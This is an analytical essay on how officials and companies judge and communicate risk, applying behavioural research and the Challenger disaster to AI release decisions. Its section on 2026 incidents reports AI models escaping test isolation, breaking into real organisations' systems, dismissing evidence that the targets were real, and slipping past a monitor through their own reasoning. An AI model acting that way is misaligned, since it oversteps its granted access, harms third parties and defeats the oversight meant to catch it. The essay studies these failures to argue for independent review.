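In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs put the Bay of Pigs invasion's chance of success at about 30% but told President Kennedy only that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds, according to Friedman, Baker and colleagues. Many officials still worry, as Kent's "poets" did, that numbers give a false sense of precision, and they fear that a number will encourage leaders to act on a guess.

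*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges. Of these, 208 read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Some read, for example, that the hostages were "likely" to be in a certain compound, while others read that there was a 65% chance. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. The other 199 officials read only the hostage story.

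| Group | Change in support for acting when probabilities were numbers |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, three stories | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| 199 officials, hostage story only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public, three stories | −0.45 |

The 199 officials also favored waiting more strongly when they saw numbers (4.11) than when they saw words (3.14). Both differences for this group are about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. These results don't suggest that numbers make officials reckless, but the result for the larger group is too weak to show that numbers make them cautious. Friedman and colleagues don't know whether the numbers made people think harder about the risks or just put them off the plan.

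A company deciding whether to release a model now or test it for longer faces a similar choice. But the probabilities in the stories were mostly between a third and four-fifths. A 35% chance of hurting civilians is an obvious reason to hesitate, but an official might find "1 in 100,000" more reassuring than "very low".

The researchers also had officials estimate probabilities themselves, for questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in numbers made errors about 14% larger than those made by officials who chose from seven phrases, mainly because their answers were more extreme. Among the more accurate half of the officials, the difference was not significant. This is a reason to carefully choose and train the people who produce estimates, but not a good reason to stop them from using numbers.

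Overconfidence is a bigger problem than the choice between words and numbers. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 judgments by 1,894 officials from over 40 NATO members and partners. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

Some officials first spent two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average error score fell from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but answering "50%" to every question would have scored 0.250. These were quick survey answers, and officials presumably take more care over real decisions. We also can't tell from the survey how well they judge a chance of 1 in 100,000. Still, a minister who dismisses a specialist's estimate because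 an AI catastrophe feels practically impossible is relying on the kind of intuitive judgment that scored poorly here.

### Politicians and bad investments

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving politicians and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. One was a well-known problem about a disease. In the classic version, 600 people will die unless the government acts. Some participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. Others choose between the same options described as 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths. The table uses figures from *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

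| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble when the problem described gains | 41% | 36% |
| Took the gamble when the problem described losses | 80% | 71% |
| Put more money into a loan programme that had missed its target | 84% | 71% |
| Kept the economic plan presented as the status quo | 67% | 64% |

The wording changed politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35. The test included 154 politicians, so the gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance, but the effect on politicians was clear. Someone who presents options for an AI model should therefore give both the deaths each option would prevent and the deaths that would still occur.

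The loan programme produced the largest difference between politicians and citizens. The government had invested $500 million, and returns had fallen short of officials' projections by $50 million in one version of the scenario and $200 million in the other. The department now wanted another $100 million, which it said would recover everything. Sheffer and colleagues see the politicians' support as reluctance to abandon a past investment. However, that reluctance should have raised support when the loss was larger, and support was slightly lower when the loss was $200 million (81%) than when it was $50 million (86%). The politicians may instead have believed the new projection, although the department's last one had been wrong.

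That would be just as worrying for AI. A developer that has spent heavily on a model may tell its board that one more round of safety work will make the model safe to release. The board should ask how accurate the developer's earlier predictions were.

### Good news counts for more

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied how people in international development respond to new evidence. About a fifth of the 400 participants were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, using sliders to rate how likely each possible effect was. They then saw results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected, with wide or narrow uncertainty ranges, and estimated again.

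People adjusted their estimates further towards good results than towards bad ones. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the new evidence and 1 means adopting it completely, the difference was about 0.17, although it was smaller and not significant when Vivalt and Coville excluded answers outside that scale. People also paid too little attention to the width of the ranges. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six studies, a typical participant would think the programme 9% more effective than the evidence justified, and the range they thought plausible would be 31% too narrow. These biases did not differ significantly between policymakers and researchers.

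People did better when they saw the number of people studied instead of the equivalent range. Reports on AI safeguards could easily do the same by giving the number of tests. The true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 10% after no failures in 30 tests, but only as high as 0.1% after no failures in 3,000. Many people will find the number of tests easier to interpret than those percentages.

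Uncertainty affected how people wanted to spend real money. When 308 participants divided funds between cash transfers, school meals and further research, those who saw wide ranges for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less to them and 5.7 points more to research. An AI company's board that saw an honest range for the risk might similarly pay for more testing.

There is also evidence that research changes what officials do, not just how they answer surveys. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020), a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors would pay to learn research results. Telling mayors that reminder letters persuade people to pay taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But letters are cheap and bring in money within months. A safeguard against event C in the illustrative case could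 cost 50 million dollars a year, and its buyers would almost certainly never see it prevent anything.

### What quiet years teach

People who read about a rare event often give it too much weight, as prospect theory predicts, while people who learn about it from experience tend to give it too little. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), students chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is an average loss of 3.2. Of the students who read these odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons to sample outcomes.

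Small samples explain much of the difference. A typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times before choosing. Someone who sampled the risky option seven times had a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss.

AI executives read risk estimates, but they also live through years in which nothing terrible happens. Event B has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, so the probability of ten years without it is 99%. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, that probability would still be 90%. A board that initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right should be only 52% confident in the lower one after ten years without the event, and its average estimate should fall from 0.55% to 0.53% a year. The board would therefore be wrong to feel much safer after those ten years. It would need about 325 years without the event to become 95% confident in the lower figure.

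A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. It should be more informative than a quiet year. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or narrowly escaped failure. They rated the manager of the near miss about as highly as the successful one.

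In further experiments, people who read about near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Better formats for presenting risk may therefore not be enough, because a manager could read the right number, remember it and still take more risk.

*The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes an abstract reporting that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. An article from AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, says research consistently finds that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them. But in three studies, messages that stressed accountability and the importance of a project made business students and NASA staff examine near misses more critically.

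### Were the 2026 incidents warnings?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to the software developer Willison (2026), this prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. These were real break-ins, and were near misses only in that they could have done much more damage.

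Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise focused on how companies secure their test environments. Treating the incidents as operational failures is partly reassuring, because a company can fix a faulty connection without worrying about the model.

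By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, after a closer study found that the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model had stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real, but when researchers reran the episode from earlier points, it usually went on attacking. The model had stopped by luck, which was easy to mistake for good behaviour, much as the manager's luck was in Dillon and Tinsley's experiment.

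A board could get very different impressions of these events from two accurate numbers. The original search found break-ins in six of 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 23,500. In a simulated version of one incident, the most troubling model, Claude Mythos 5, took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is better but hardly reassuring. The 1 in 23,500 figure includes many runs in which the model may never have come near a real system, while the 80% figure comes from a situation with a strong temptation to act harmfully.

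Anthropic and OpenAI both made changes. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) a month after the first disclosure. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring, stronger isolation of tests and stricter controls on training. Anthropic also added tests for the behaviour it had missed, set requirements for outside testing partners and gave METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. It had already raised its rating for misalignment risk in August. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules and extended its monitoring.

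On balance, the companies treated the incidents as warnings once they knew about them. The delay in finding them is more worrying. Anthropic's first search missed an incident from January, which the company did not find until August. One of its new monitors would also have missed the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

### *Challenger*

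An organisation can notice its near misses and be reassured by them, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, and managers came to regard some damage as acceptable. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed in cold weather, and all seven people on board died.

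The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. In his appendix to the commission's report (1986), Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

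Before the accident, the shuttle's record could not have settled the disagreement between the engineers and the managers. The 24 successful flights had a probability of 79% if the engineers' figure was right and almost 100% if the managers' was. With the accident included, the record favoured the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights over the whole programme.

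Poor presentation contributed too. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it was too cold to fly, but their charts did not compare temperature with seal damage across all the flights. The commission later made that comparison and found that seals had suffered heat damage on each of the four coldest flights but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. The statistician Edward Tufte has argued that a clear graph might have stopped the launch. Some of the engineers dispute this, partly because they did not have all the temperatures that night.

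Feynman thought NASA's managers had either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect the agency's funding or were astonishingly out of touch with their own engineers. He warned against letting public relations take precedence over reality, "for nature cannot be fooled". A better graph would not have fixed this wider problem. The managers' estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure was clearly expressed, but anyone who relied on it would have thought the shuttle about a thousand times safer than the engineers did.

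### Who gains from a low estimate?

Even an honest risk team at an AI developer may work for people who want to release the model. Staff who produce a high estimate of the risk may delay a product, disappoint colleagues and reduce the value of their own shares. Some people gain from high estimates, such as a safety consultant who wants more work or a founder who wants investors to think the technology is powerful. But the person who presents a company's risk to its regulator usually has more to gain from a low estimate.

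There is good evidence from banking that such incentives affect estimates. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German banks that could use their own models to determine how much capital they needed. The banks reported lower probabilities of default for loans under their own models than for comparable loans under the older rules, but more of the loans under the banks' own models defaulted. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than they had reported.

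A fixed limit gives people a number to aim for. Suppose a regulator allows a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of event C, and a developer's honest estimate is 1 in 20,000. The developer gets this estimate by multiplying four numbers, as in the earlier formula for event C. If the developer lowers each number by a third, the estimate falls to about 1 in 101,000 and the model passes. Each change might look reasonable, because nobody knows any of the numbers to within a third.

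*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found something similar with factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid reported many readings just below the legal limit, when the true emissions were usually higher.

### Independent review

Duflo and colleagues also tested a remedy. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

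This is strong evidence for independent review, but reviewers cannot measure a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe the way they can remeasure a chimney's emissions. Reviewers of AI systems can still recheck much of what goes into an estimate, including test results, incident records and whether the safeguards work. An agreement with Anthropic gives METR some of the access this requires. However, Anthropic entered it voluntarily and for an initial eight weeks, whereas Gujarat's factories could not choose a more lenient auditor.

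In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue that independent bodies should help set the thresholds as well as check whether models have crossed them. They object that Google alone decides where its threshold is, whether a model has reached it and what to do next. Food and drug companies cannot be the sole judges of their products' safety. The conflict of interest is similar, but a drug regulator can ask for a trial with thousands of patients, and an AI regulator has no equivalent test for a catastrophe.

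### Deciding in advance

A company can also agree on how it will respond to results before it sees them. This makes it harder to explain away bad news or let money already spent influence the decision. Medical researchers often do this. In the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone treatment with 16,608 women, researchers set a limit on breast cancer risk in advance. When the results crossed that limit in 2002, an independent committee recommended stopping, and the trial ended about three years early.

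Agreeing in advance also saves time. Before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh, the United Nations arranged to send cash to poor families as soon as forecasts reached a set level. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) found that families who got the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating than similar families the programme did not reach. The families were not randomly chosen, but the result supports acting on a forecast before the damage occurs.

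Some AI companies have rules for how to respond when a model reaches a given level of risk. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks in 2025, and Newman and colleagues report that the company responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. OpenAI's framework specified what its leaders should do once Astra was rated Critical. The weakness of such rules is that companies can rewrite them, as Anthropic did with two of its thresholds.

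An action tied to an event is harder to manipulate than one tied to an estimate. A company could agree that whenever a model enters a real system without permission, all similar tests will stop until an outside reviewer has examined the incident. Nobody would first have to decide whether the incident was a warning. The rule would sometimes stop work over a trivial mistake. It would also give staff a reason not to report incidents, so the company would need automatic monitoring.

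### Separating assessors from deciders

Companies can also keep the people who estimate a risk apart from the people who want to take it. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) rated how strong and independent risk management was at large American banks. Banks with higher ratings before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it. This is weaker evidence than the trial in Gujarat, because cautious banks may be more likely to give their risk managers power.

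A separate safety office isn't independent if its funding comes from the project it assesses. NASA set up a new safety office after *Challenger*, but in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam struck the wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster. The accident board found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money, and recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs.

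Assessors who are separate from a project know less about it and may hear of problems late. Separation also does no good if their warnings stop with a middle manager. The officials who approved *Challenger*'s launch did not know that the booster company's engineers had at first advised against it. An AI company's chief risk assessor therefore needs the right to present an estimate, with its range and any dissent, directly to the board.
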